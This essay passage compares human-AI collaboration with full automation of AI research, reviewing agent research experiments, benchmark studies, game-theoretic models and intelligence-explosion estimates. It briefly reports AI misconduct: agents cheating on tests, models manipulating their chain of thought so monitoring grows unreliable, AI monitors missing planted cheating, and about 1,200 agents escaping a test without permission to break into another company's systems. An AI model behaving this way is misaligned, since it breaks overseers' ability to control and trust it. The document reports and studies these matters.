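Agents made the same mistake in a test where they had no score to raise. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two human-written papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about how a model that works with tables of data can detect that new data differ from what it expects. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on AI, computing power for experiments and full use of the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as conference submissions.

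Both of the agents' papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including large literature reviews, hundreds of experiments and repairs to crashed machines. They had started with hypotheses much like those of the human authors, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data and then presented the weak negative results as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both left more than half of their AI budget unspent.

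The agents sent their drafts to several AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the human experts later named. Serious objections called for redesigning the experiment, but the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this partly to the agents giving similar weight to the fatal problems and the many minor ones listed alongside them in the reviews. A person might have fixed this with one message on the second day, telling the agent that hand-picked examples would be a fatal flaw in the paper. Kirgis and colleagues did not test that because they wanted to see what the agents could do alone.

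The reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the papers, either of which could have made them harsher. But some of the faults had little to do with taste. Both papers broke the conference's page limit, for example, and Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol. The small sample is a bigger limitation, because two empirical papers cannot represent all AI research. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is this open-ended. If most progress comes from many small improvements, as Anthropic argues, agents could automate much of that work and still fail at projects like these.

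The agents were also more honest than those in InnovationEval. They dropped attractive early claims when the evidence went against them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they hid or misrepresented results. The two tests used mostly different models, which may explain the difference, but the tasks may also have contributed. InnovationEval gave agents a score to beat, which they could raise by repeating a run, but repeating a run doesn't answer a reviewer who thinks the whole experiment is badly designed.

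AI-written papers have occasionally done better in blind review. In 2025, one of three papers by a later version of The AI Scientist scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because a developer can submit many cheap papers and report only the successes. Conference acceptance also depends heavily on luck. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and found that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

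### What human direction added

AutoBenchmark, by Li and colleagues at Meta, is the most direct test of whether people improve an agent's research. The agent must build a benchmark for other research agents. The task is much more open-ended than speeding up code, because nobody can specify in advance exactly what a good benchmark looks like.

The agent, which runs on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, decides what to measure, looks for sources, and writes ten tasks and the rules for grading them. Other models then try to solve the tasks, and AI judges check that the benchmark is correct, feasible and useful, and that it measures what it is supposed to. The agent uses all this feedback to revise its work, for ten rounds in total. Each round starts from the hardest version so far that passed every check, because developers can't learn which model is stronger or what is left to improve from a test that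 every model passes.

Li and colleagues varied the help the agent got at the start. In one run, it had only general rules and chose its own subject. In others, a person either described the benchmark in one sentence or wrote detailed instructions and selected the sources. Two of the benchmarks came from people's ideas. Rebuttal Bench tests whether a model can tell if an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. Graveyard Bench tests whether a model proposes research ideas that others have already tried without success.

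The table gives the final scores of Claude Opus 5 and Nemotron, a smaller Nvidia model. The agent never saw either model's results. Lower scores mean a harder benchmark.

| Benchmark | Human direction | Claude Opus 5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the agent | None | 98.0 | 80 |
| Rebuttal Bench | One sentence | 83.1 | 81 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Detailed, with selected sources | 65.9 | 39.1 |
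| Graveyard Bench | One sentence | 90.7 | 75.4 |
| Graveyard Bench | Detailed, with selected sources | 84.4 | 52 |

Working alone, the agent produced a benchmark that Opus 5 almost completely solved. With detailed direction it produced harder ones, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Li and colleagues did only one unaided run, and since the agent chose its own subject, it may have picked an easy one. Comparing brief with detailed direction on the same benchmark is fairer. Detailed direction lowered Opus 5's score by 17.2 points on Rebuttal Bench but only 6.3 on Graveyard Bench. With ten tasks, each is worth up to ten points of the average, so one task could account for the 6.3-point difference. Nemotron's scores fell by much more, 41.9 and 23.4 points, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the overall pattern.

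When the agent received more detailed direction, it also received better source material. It may have improved because a person told it how to build the benchmark, because a person found good sources, or both. Both are human contributions, but a developer who wants to automate the work would need to know which one mattered. A better search tool might replace the person who selects sources, but the person who knows what makes a good test would be harder to replace.

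A second experiment compares the two. In SilentTrain Bench, models repair bugs that make training worse without causing a crash. After five rounds the agent had stopped making progress, and Muse Spark was still scoring above 92. Li and colleagues then split the run in two, keeping the same agent, goal and sources. In one branch the agent continued alone, and in the other a person gave it three instructions: give the solver a task that takes several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and grade each repair by how the repaired code behaves. Muse Spark's final score was 64.2 with this advice and 88.1 without it, and Nemotron's was 48.8 with it and 83.8 without.

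This is the cleanest evidence so far that people can improve an agent's research, since selected sources can't explain the difference. But Li and colleagues split only one run, so part of the difference could be luck. The advice was brief but specific, and came when the agent was stuck. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied also got stuck, and kept refining weak papers for days.

A benchmark can be hard because it is broken, and Muse Spark 1.1 both built the benchmarks and judged whether the harder ones were good. Its judging caught some serious defects. In one version, files that the solver could read gave away the answers. In another, the agent cited a chapter of a statistics textbook but had saved only a university department's home page. However, Muse Spark 1.1 may have missed faults that a person would notice. Li and colleagues also have a stake in the result, because one of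 them, Weston, proposed co-improvement. AutoBenchmark shows that this agent did better with human direction than without it, but the study had no group of people building benchmarks without AI, so it doesn't show whether the combination did better than people would have done alone.

### Choosing what to do next

People helped most in AutoBenchmark by deciding what to build and how. Anthropic has tested models on a smaller kind of decision, choosing the next step in an investigation, using its researchers' Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026. The researchers were investigating problems such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour that delayed the work, showed models only what had happened before that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged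 whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

When a person had chosen a poor next step, Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, suggested a better one 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic repeated the test at 127 moments when the person's next step was strong, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

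Neither figure describes an ordinary day's research, which contains both kinds of moment. If a share q of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong, the model would have the better idea in this share of cases:

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

This exceeds one half only when q is above about 0.68. On these numbers, handing every decision to the model would help only a researcher who went wrong more than two thirds of the time. The model would still have the better idea in a substantial minority of cases, so a researcher who could recognise its good suggestions and ignore the rest would do better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since people often fail to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

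The judging has two weaknesses. A Claude model compared another Claude model's ideas with a person's, and it may have favored suggestions similar to its own. Also, nobody carried out the models' suggestions. The judge had a record of the results of the person's choice, including everything that went wrong, but could only predict the results of the model's. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more reliable than either number alone, because both models were tested on the same moments.

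Choosing the next step is also much easier than choosing what to study. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored these and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This matches the weak benchmark that Li and colleagues' agent built alone, and this time people did the judging. But the models are improving: METR rated recent ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

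*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI's proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. The comparison covers only one scholar in one field, and a leading scholar's published work is a high standard. Still, the result suggests that people could hand over the design of experiments to AI well before they hand over the choice of question.

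Some dispute that people are still ahead. Hall and Myers mention analyses in which AI's "experimental research taste" has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. That term covers the ability to direct one's own experiments, which may not include recognising which questions are worth asking. When an agent picks its own question and writes a weak paper, either the idea or the execution could be at fault. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, avoids this ambiguity by giving agents a research direction from a paper's author.

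### The best arrangement for each kind of task

On tasks with a fixed score that agents can raise through many small changes, agents alone have done better than people alone. Nobody has shown that adding a person improves the score. People are more useful before the search, when they choose a score that reflects what they want, and after it, when they check that the gain holds outside the test. In the weak-supervision experiment, this check uncovered the main problem.

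People still produce better research on open questions than agents working alone. The evidence comes from only two conference papers and one training method, but all three support this conclusion, and the agents failed for similar reasons. Agents with human direction probably do better than agents alone. They may well do better than people alone too, because agents can run hundreds of experiments without help and people can tell them when to start again. No experiment has compared all three groups on an open question in AI research, so the comparison with people alone relies on combining results from different studies.

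People are also better at choosing the research question, but this advantage is the most likely to shrink soon. Models went from clearly inadequate to borderline at designing evaluations within a year, and most of the agents in these experiments ran on models that their developers have since replaced. A company that wants people to choose the questions permanently would need a reason besides this advantage, which it would have to reassess with each new model.

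## What are the arguments for and against each goal?

Weston and Foerster want people to remain necessary to AI research even after AI has overtaken them at most of it, so their argument cannot rely only on people being better at choosing questions. They also argue that collaboration would be faster and safer. Supporters of full automation point to what cheaper and faster research could achieve, including research on safety, and some think that someone else will automate AI research even if they don't.

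### Finding new ideas sooner

Weston and Foerster argue for the speed of collaboration roughly like this:

1. AI still lacks some major new ideas, comparable to the ones that changed the field before.
2. People and AI currently excel at quite different parts of research.
3. A team with both sets of skills will find those ideas sooner than AI working alone.
4. Developers who want to reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, should therefore build AI that is good at doing research with people.

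They support the first premise with historical examples. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning popular, depended on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Models that follow instructions depended on new examples written by people and a new way to train on human feedback. Each advance took researchers years and many dead ends. Better research tools would probably have helped. But these researchers worked before AI could do research, so the examples cannot show that a team of humans and AI beats AI alone.

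The second premise is true today but may not stay true. Agents failed to invent a good training method in InnovationEval, which supports the premise for now. However, Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to outpace people "in more and more dimensions". In their follow-up to the proposal, Li and colleagues expect the benefit of human direction to change as models become more powerful. They also expect that training AI to collaborate will strengthen mixed teams, and they have not measured which effect is larger. The argument from speed is therefore a good reason to collaborate now, but not once AI does better by itself.

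Weston and Foerster want developers to train AI directly for collaboration because direct training is how AI became good at coding. Current models have research skills only as a by-product of general training.

### Steering the research

They also argue that collaboration is safer and more likely to end well for people, because those who take part in every step have more chances to see where the research is going and change its direction than they would with an autonomous system. Weston and Foerster point out that even some supporters of autonomous learning accept that it "provides fewer opportunities for humans to intervene".

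In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist and AI researcher Conitzer (2026) doubts that people could make good use of those chances. He imagines a process in which AI does all the work and people approve each step. They might stop understanding the process and let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. Conitzer compares them to a judge who has to decide on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, people will find it hard to contradict a superhuman AI about its even more capable successor. In the extreme case, he thinks, asking people for feedback might be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

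These are analogies, and Conitzer gives no figures on how often judges defer. The pooled experiments described in the previous section include the opposite mistake, in which people overruled an AI that was right. Steering fails in both cases because people cannot tell good work from bad.

Collaboration keeps people able to steer AI research for longer than supervision alone does, though it cannot guarantee that they will keep up. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that people who do less AI research could lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems. In the maths project, someone who has spent months choosing problems and reading wrong answers is more likely to question a two-point gain than a manager who reads one memo a month.

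### Correcting a badly chosen goal

Weston and Foerster also worry about the goal an autonomous system is given, because nobody knows how to define "solving AI" so that it covers everything people need. The system may therefore achieve the wrong goal, while people who share the research can notice the mistake and change the goal. Suppose the agents in the maths project have to raise exam scores, and the model learns to give correct answers with explanations that no pupil can follow. The agents would count this as a success, but a teacher on the team would object after reading a few of the explanations.

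People can also choose bad goals, and they can correct only the flaws they notice. A bigger difficulty is that Weston and Foerster expect successful collaboration to produce a superintelligence that can improve itself, as the autonomous route would. They reply that people will have had more opportunities to guide the process by then. This is a sensible reason to prefer collaboration, but it does not explain why people would remain necessary afterwards. The system could continue without them, so people would keep a role only if someone insisted on it.

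Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) give a reason to insist on human-AI collaboration indefinitely. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, they reject any time limit on human oversight because some of their arguments for it will always apply. For example, AI can learn prejudice and deception from human data, and people have not rid themselves of either over many generations. But the paper is about AI in general, and the "responsible human oversight" it calls for is a smaller role than taking part in the research.

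In *Import AI 437*, Jack Clark calls co-improvement a sensible goal but doubts that developers can achieve it. He wonders whether Weston and Foerster are "grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist", and answers "Perhaps". He also suggests that researchers who see automated AI R&D approaching may be expressing their anxiety in a position paper, but their anxiety has no bearing on whether they are right. Clark does not argue that collaboration would be worse than automation. His doubt is about whether companies will choose collaboration, which depends partly on what companies such as his own, Anthropic, decide.

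### Cheaper AI and faster science

The simplest argument for automating AI research is that more capable AI could do a great deal of good, and automation would deliver it sooner and at lower cost. OpenAI expects automation to bring down the cost of advanced AI so that people worldwide can benefit. Jeff Clune, a researcher, co-founded a company called Recursive Superintelligence to build self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he writes that superintelligence could cure all diseases, provide almost free personal education, and supply what people need without further damage to the planet. He accepts that the risks are tremendous but thinks the benefits outweigh them.

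Chan and colleagues agree that very fast AI progress could bring some benefits forward by years or decades. But *From AGI to ASI* points out that there is a limit to how much AI can speed up work that involves physical manipulation. Saving two years of AI research may therefore bring a cure forward by much less than two years.

More importantly, Clune's hopes are a reason to want very capable AI, which Weston and Foerster want as well. To justify removing people from the research, the benefit of the time saved has to exceed the cost of the added risk. If removing people brings benefits worth *b* a year forward by *t* years, but raises the chance of a catastrophe that would cost *L* by *q*, then it is worth doing only if

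b × t > q × L

Clune estimates none of these quantities, so his claim that the benefits outweigh the risks is a personal judgement. The claim is also about self-improving AI as a whole, but choosing between the two goals requires comparing the benefits and risks of building it with and without people.

### Letting AI solve alignment

OpenAI also argues that automated research would make AI safer:

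1. More capable AI will require better methods of alignment and monitoring than anyone has now.
2. People may not find those methods in time by themselves.
3. A system that can do AI research can also do research on alignment.
4. Building an automated researcher is therefore part of making AI safe.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki supports the second premise. He writes that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models apply what they learn in training to new situations, and that people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He adds that alignment has usually advanced together with AI in general. For example, developers could monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, only once they had built models that reason this way.

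His own essay also shows that such methods are fragile. OpenAI relies heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, which Pachocki says is becoming less reliable for three reasons. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages that trainers have to supervise, which may teach them to make the reasoning look good. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely and says it cannot assume that progress in alignment will keep pace with capabilities.

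Conitzer thinks that fully automating alignment research is "a contradiction in terms", because building the AI that takes over the research is itself alignment work, and the last that people would do. If they get it wrong, that AI's successors inherit the problem. He is happy for AI to help with alignment research, but calls relying on a fully automated process a "Hail Mary". *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a related worry, that alignment may be harder to automate than capabilities because some of its tasks are "unsafe to verify". For instance, nobody can safely test whether an AI would seize power by giving it a real opportunity to do so.

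AI is not yet a dependable check on other AI either. Li and colleagues asked eight models to find the cheating commands in their records of research agents. The best, Claude Opus 5, found an average of 73% of the cheating commands in a record, and 70% of the commands it flagged were cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol found 69%, but only 55% of the commands it flagged were cheating. The models might do better or worse on cheating that the team had not planted, but a company that let AI check its alignment research in this way would miss a good deal of cheating.

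OpenAI's argument therefore strongly supports using AI in alignment research, but gives weaker support to removing people from it. To justify removing people, OpenAI would also have to show that alignment research would be too slow with them involved. This is most likely to be true if capabilities research is already moving too fast for people to keep up, a situation that automation would help create.

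Pachocki also thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that they are needed to defend against dangerous AI, for example by securing computer systems and stopping rogue agents. Kahn calls this circular, since it responds to the dangers of powerful AI by building more of it. The argument is not quite circular if the dangerous AI belongs to someone else, because OpenAI might have to keep up with a reckless rival even if it would prefer that everyone slowed down.

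Pachocki wants all developers to slow down. He writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share minimum safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. His argument for building quickly therefore depends on how likely developers are to fail to coordinate.

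### Someone will build it anyway

Clune makes a more general version of this argument. He believes that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, and that it will go better if the work is done by careful, safety-minded people. He therefore feels compelled to take part, though he respects researchers who refuse.

Holding this belief can help make it true. Conitzer shows how, using a game in which two developers each decide whether to start RSI. A developer that starts RSI gains a benefit of 1, but RSI also causes each developer expected damage *d*. In one version of the game, RSI is either safe for everyone or disastrous for everyone, so the danger is the same whether one or both start. The table gives one developer's payoff when *d* is 1.5.

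| | The other developer starts RSI | The other developer refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Start RSI | 1 − d = −0.5 | 1 − d = −0.5 |
| Refrain | −d = −1.5 | 0 |

Each developer is better off starting if the other is going to start, because the damage will happen anyway and it may as well have the benefit, but better off refraining if the other refrains. Both outcomes are stable, but both developers prefer that neither starts. Conitzer compares them to neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Each lights candles because the other does, although neither would if they lived there alone.

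The table also shows how confident a developer needs to be that the other will refrain before it should refrain too. Let *p* be the probability that the other refrains. Refraining then has an expected payoff of −d(1 − p), which exceeds 1 − d when p is greater than 1/d. With d at 1.5, a developer should refrain if it is more than two thirds sure that the other will. Announcements that RSI is inevitable lower that confidence, and a reliable way to verify that others have stopped would raise it.

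In Conitzer's other version, a second RSI process adds its own damage. Each developer then gains 1 − d by starting, whatever the other does. If d is 0.75, both start and each ends up with −0.5, although each would have had 0 if both had refrained. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Trust is not enough to solve it, because a developer gains by starting even if it is certain that the other will refrain, so someone would have to enforce an agreement. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two versions.

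In both versions, a developer who believes that d is below 1 starts RSI regardless of what anyone else does. Clune holds roughly this belief, since he thinks the benefits outweigh the risks. It would justify his work even if RSI were not inevitable, and a developer who acts on it makes RSI harder to avoid for those who think the danger is greater. However, the game has only two players, and they agree about the danger. With many companies and countries involved, one confident developer is enough to make Clune's prediction come true. Careful people might then still do some good by taking part, unless their work also speeds up the race.

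### The intelligence-explosion argument

The main argument against full automation is that AI progress could become too fast for people to control. Pachocki, Clark and Clune helped write Chan and colleagues' version of this argument, so some people who are building automated research take it seriously too.

Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research labour, from people and AI together. Chan and colleagues model progress as

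dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ is how much additional labour helps and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation, better software allows more or better AI researchers to run on the same computers, so E grows in proportion to A. Substituting this into the formula gives the growth rate of software quality:

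(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, progress speeds up as software improves. If it is smaller, progress slows down.

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages from Ho and Whitfill's 2025 study of three subfields of AI research. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is by then more than ten times as fast as today.

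The estimate is very uncertain. In two of the three subfields, the plausible range for λ/β includes values below 1, which would mean that progress slows. Computing power also grew rapidly over the period the data cover, so some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on more computers. The calculation also leaves out limits on computing power and data. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* says such explosions assume that the loop is closed, so that models can keep improving themselves, and that it amplifies itself, so that each improvement leads to a bigger one. Chan and colleagues assume the first when they assume full automation, and the historical data give only moderate support to the second.

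If an explosion did happen, they see three main dangers:

- Capabilities could outpace society's defences. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture and distribute vaccines.
- People could lose control of AI, especially if a misaligned system influenced the training of its successors. About 1,200 OpenAI agents have already worked together without permission to get out of a test and break into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company.
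- A company or state with a sudden lead could overpower the institutions that normally restrain it.

These dangers are a reason to keep people in the research even if they are no better at it than AI. E can grow in proportion to A only if nothing has to wait for a person, so permanently leaving part of the work to people limits that growth, as in Amdahl's law. But Weston and Foerster cannot easily claim both this advantage and greater speed. Collaboration may be faster while AI still lacks good ideas and slower once it has them, and the limit matters only in the second case.

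The number of AI researchers would also make collaboration difficult. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day, and that a researcher's day of work corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. That would be enough for 20 million expert-level AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. A company with 2,000 human researchers would have 10,000 AI researchers for each of them. The human researchers could not work closely with all of the AI researchers, so the humans would have to choose which decisions to share.

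Chan and colleagues want governments to find out how far the automation of AI research has gone, develop ways to constrain it, and prepare for its effects. They do not ask developers to adopt human-AI collaboration as a goal.

### Is collaboration only a stage?

The hardest objection to treating the two goals as separate is that one may turn into the other:

1. When people work with agents, they leave records of what they corrected and why.
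2. Developers can use these records to train agents that need less correction.
3. Once agents need little correction, a company that removes people works faster than one that keeps them.
4. Companies that compete on speed will therefore turn collaboration into automation, even if none of them intended to.

Developers have begun to use such records. Li and colleagues based simulated users on them so that training could continue without the real people, but the larger model needed more correction after training than before. The second premise is plausible, but this experiment does not confirm it.

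It is least certain for the decisions that matter most. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the research, concludes that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and maths, and degrades elsewhere. Models that reward themselves learn to exploit flaws in their own judgement. A log cannot show whether a researcher was right to stop the maths project on its third day. An agent trained on many such logs might learn to predict what researchers would say, including their mistakes. Li and colleagues want to automate much of the rest of benchmark design, but they write that deciding which problems are worth pursuing is a judgement "we do not yet know how to delegate".

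The third premise depends on timing. A company that removed people too early would lose time because its agents would spend days refining weak ideas. But once a rival got the timing right, a company that had promised to keep people would have to accept being slower.

So collaboration probably won't last by itself. But the two goals still differ, because developers can use the same records differently. A developer that wants full automation would reward agents for needing fewer corrections, while one that wants lasting collaboration could reward them for asking about the right decisions and making their work easy to check. Their approaches would diverge when people started to slow the agents down.

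### What researchers expect

Many AI researchers think of collaboration as a stage on the way to full automation. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Seventeen described a gradual progression, which Field and colleagues divide into three stages: AI speeds up researchers, then handles parts of the research under human direction, and finally runs complete research cycles. A professor predicted that in the last stage people would become the bottleneck and "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

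Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The concern that it would make other AI risks worse came up in 18 interviews, and the fear that society could not adapt in time came up in 17. Six participants worried about the concentration of power, and six about people losing their jobs or their relevance. Academics tended to be more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, but only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

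Field and colleagues asked about expectations, risks and rules, and do not report how many participants would choose collaboration over automation. Their results suggest that researchers are worried about full automation, but not that most support Weston and Foerster's alternative. The sample was also small and not random. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and many of them had published on the subject or been recommended by a colleague. Agents have become much more capable since the interviews, which may have changed opinions in either direction.

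### What would make collaboration last?

Collaboration could last because people still improve the research, because buyers prefer it, or because rules require it.

People can improve the research without being better than AI, but their contribution has to be worth the wait. Suppose agents working alone in the maths project need 20 one-day rounds of experiments to find a good filter. If a researcher takes another day to review each round, working together is faster only if it reduces the number of rounds to fewer than ten. If the agents become ten times faster but a review still takes a day, they finish alone in two days, while each reviewed round takes 1.1 days. The researcher would then have to reduce the 20 rounds to one, so equally good advice may no longer be worth the wait. People could still be worth waiting for if agents alone would never ask the right question, so human input is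 most likely to be worth the wait for a few large decisions.

Buyers might prefer models whose development people took part in and understood. A hospital, for example, might want someone who can explain why a model's training changed and answer for the result. So far there is little evidence of such demand. Buyers also don't see the research behind a model, so they would have to rely on audits or the developer's word. They would have no influence over systems that a company never sells. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear view on this, half expected companies to use AI that can do AI research only internally, and a fifth expected them to release it.

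Rules could protect collaboration even when people are slower than AI and buyers don't care whether people are involved. The Beijing consensus of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, proposes that no AI system should improve itself "without explicit human approval". But a company could comply by having someone sign off at the end of a process that nobody understood. To protect collaboration, a rule would have to specify which decisions people make and what they must understand before making them.

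Agreeing on such a rule would be difficult. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One said that the more concrete a limit is, the less it captures the danger behind it, and another called verification "a nightmare". Almost all the researchers favoured more transparency.

Conitzer saw similar problems in October 2026, when he joined a group trying to list the conditions under which developers should go ahead with RSI. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in cybersecurity to preventing AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes, and one person refused to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. Conitzer thinks the members disagreed because they imagined very different outcomes. A rule about who makes research decisions might be easier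 to agree on, since people can want to keep making those decisions without agreeing on what would happen if they stopped.

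## What evidence would show that a stated goal changes a developer's decisions?

Developers still decide for themselves how much of their research to automate, so it matters whether they act on the goals they announce. A stated goal changes a decision if the developer would have decided differently without it. Nobody can observe what the developer would have done without the goal. Outsiders can only see whether a developer's conduct matches its goal, as when it says it wants an automated researcher and then gives its agents more computing power.

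### Three explanations for a match

The simplest explanation is that managers had several uses for the computing power and chose to use it for the agents because of the goal.

Competition can also explain why a developer's decisions match its stated goal. Once agents write good code, any developer that wants to keep up with its rivals will run more of them, whatever its stated goal.

The last possibility is that the goal is only for display. The company states it to investors, recruits, regulators or the public, and its researchers carry on as before. A few projects may fit the goal well enough to mention in a blog post, but most of the work is unrelated to it.

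The sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that many organisations adopt formal structures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. Adopting these structures brings legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not they help with the work. Organisations that depend on such approval then let their formal structures diverge from what their staff do each day, which sociologists call "decoupling". This can happen without anyone lying, because the people who write the policy may have little contact with the people who do the work.

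Meyer and Rowan contrast such organisations with those shaped mainly by the demands of production. An AI developer is a mix of both. Its own projects will suffer if it says its agents can do research and they can't, but no experiment fails because people gradually stop supervising the research after the developer said they would continue. Decoupling is therefore a bigger worry with promises about people than with promises about future AI capabilities.

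Later researchers found decoupling in company records. In *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), James Westphal and Edward Zajac studied American companies that announced plans to buy back their own shares. Some never bought them back, more often where top executives had power over the board. Counting shares shows whether a buy-back happened, but no similar count shows who really chose a research project. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of this research, also describes how organisations in one field tend to grow alike as ideas spread among them. If several AI developers start promising "human oversight", the phrase may have spread without the practice.

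The three explanations can apply to the same company. It might announce a goal to impress investors, attract researchers who believe in the goal, and end up with a staff who insist on pursuing it.

### When a match counts as evidence

A match supports the view that a goal matters only if it is likelier when the goal matters than when it doesn't. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs, gives the size of the effect. Let *P* be the probability, before seeing the evidence, that the goal matters. Let *a* be the probability of seeing the evidence if the goal matters, and *b* the probability of seeing it if not. Afterwards, the probability that the goal matters is

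P × a / (P × a + (1 − P) × b)

Suppose a developer announces that its goal is human-AI collaboration, and an outsider estimates the probability P that this goal changes the developer's decisions at 0.5. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Evidence | Probability if the goal matters | Probability if not | Belief if the outsider finds it | Belief if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy spending on coding agents | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
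| Giving up benchmark gains to train collaboration skills | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Heavy spending on agents hardly changes the outsider's mind, because nearly every developer spends heavily on them. Giving up benchmark gains changes it much more, although a developer is less likely to do this even if the goal matters. The last column shows that spending little on agents would be so unusual that it would cast doubt on a developer's claim to want any kind of AI research partner.

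Repeated reports of the same weak evidence don't make it stronger. If the outsider treated twenty reports of heavy spending as independent findings, their belief would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, even though all twenty reports describe the same policy.

The 0.1 in the table also combines two rival explanations, competition and display. Suppose the outsider divides the other half of the initial belief equally between them. A company that only wanted to keep up with competitors would rarely sacrifice benchmark scores, so suppose the probability is 0.05. A company that wanted to look collaborative might do it a little more often, say with probability 0.15. After the sacrifice, the probabilities are 0.80 for the goal, 0.05 for competition and 0.15 for display. Most of the remaining doubt is about display, and a second sacrifice would reduce that doubt less if the company publicised it than if the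 company kept it private.

### Signs to look for

The two goals predict different conduct in seven areas.

| Sign | If full automation guides decisions | If collaboration guides decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power by project | A growing share runs research agents, even when customers would pay for it | A protected share goes to training and testing models with researchers |
| What models earn rewards for | Finishing without help | Asking about the right decisions and making work easy to check |
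| Tests built and reported | How well agents work alone | Whether teams do better than people or agents alone |
| Hiring and team structure | Eventually, fewer researchers; teams that remove human steps | Continued hiring of researchers; teams that study how to share the work |
| Who may approve a run | Agents start larger and larger runs without asking | Named people decide, with enough information to judge |
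| When the goal costs money or time | The company funds research agents while rivals earn more from products | The company waits for people although agents could go ahead |
| After the goal changes | Human steps disappear | Human steps return or become stricter |

### Computing power and staff

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that developers track how they divide computing power among training, experiments, their own use of agents and service to customers. If a company grows, its own use and its customers' use should rise together, so a shift towards its own use suggests automation. But collaboration could cause the same shift, because researchers who work with AI also run a lot of agents. To tell the two goals apart, an outsider would need the figures for each project, which companies guard closely. In 2024, many leading developers stopped disclosing even the computing power used for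 their main training runs. The division can also change for unrelated reasons, such as a more efficient model or a fall in customer demand.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues also suggest a simpler figure, the share of research spending that goes on computing:

capital share = computing costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100

Companies already keep these accounts, but the capital share can rise even when AI has not taken over any more tasks. A developer that spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else has a capital share of 80%. If the price of computing rises by a quarter and the developer buys the same amount, its capital share rises to 83%.

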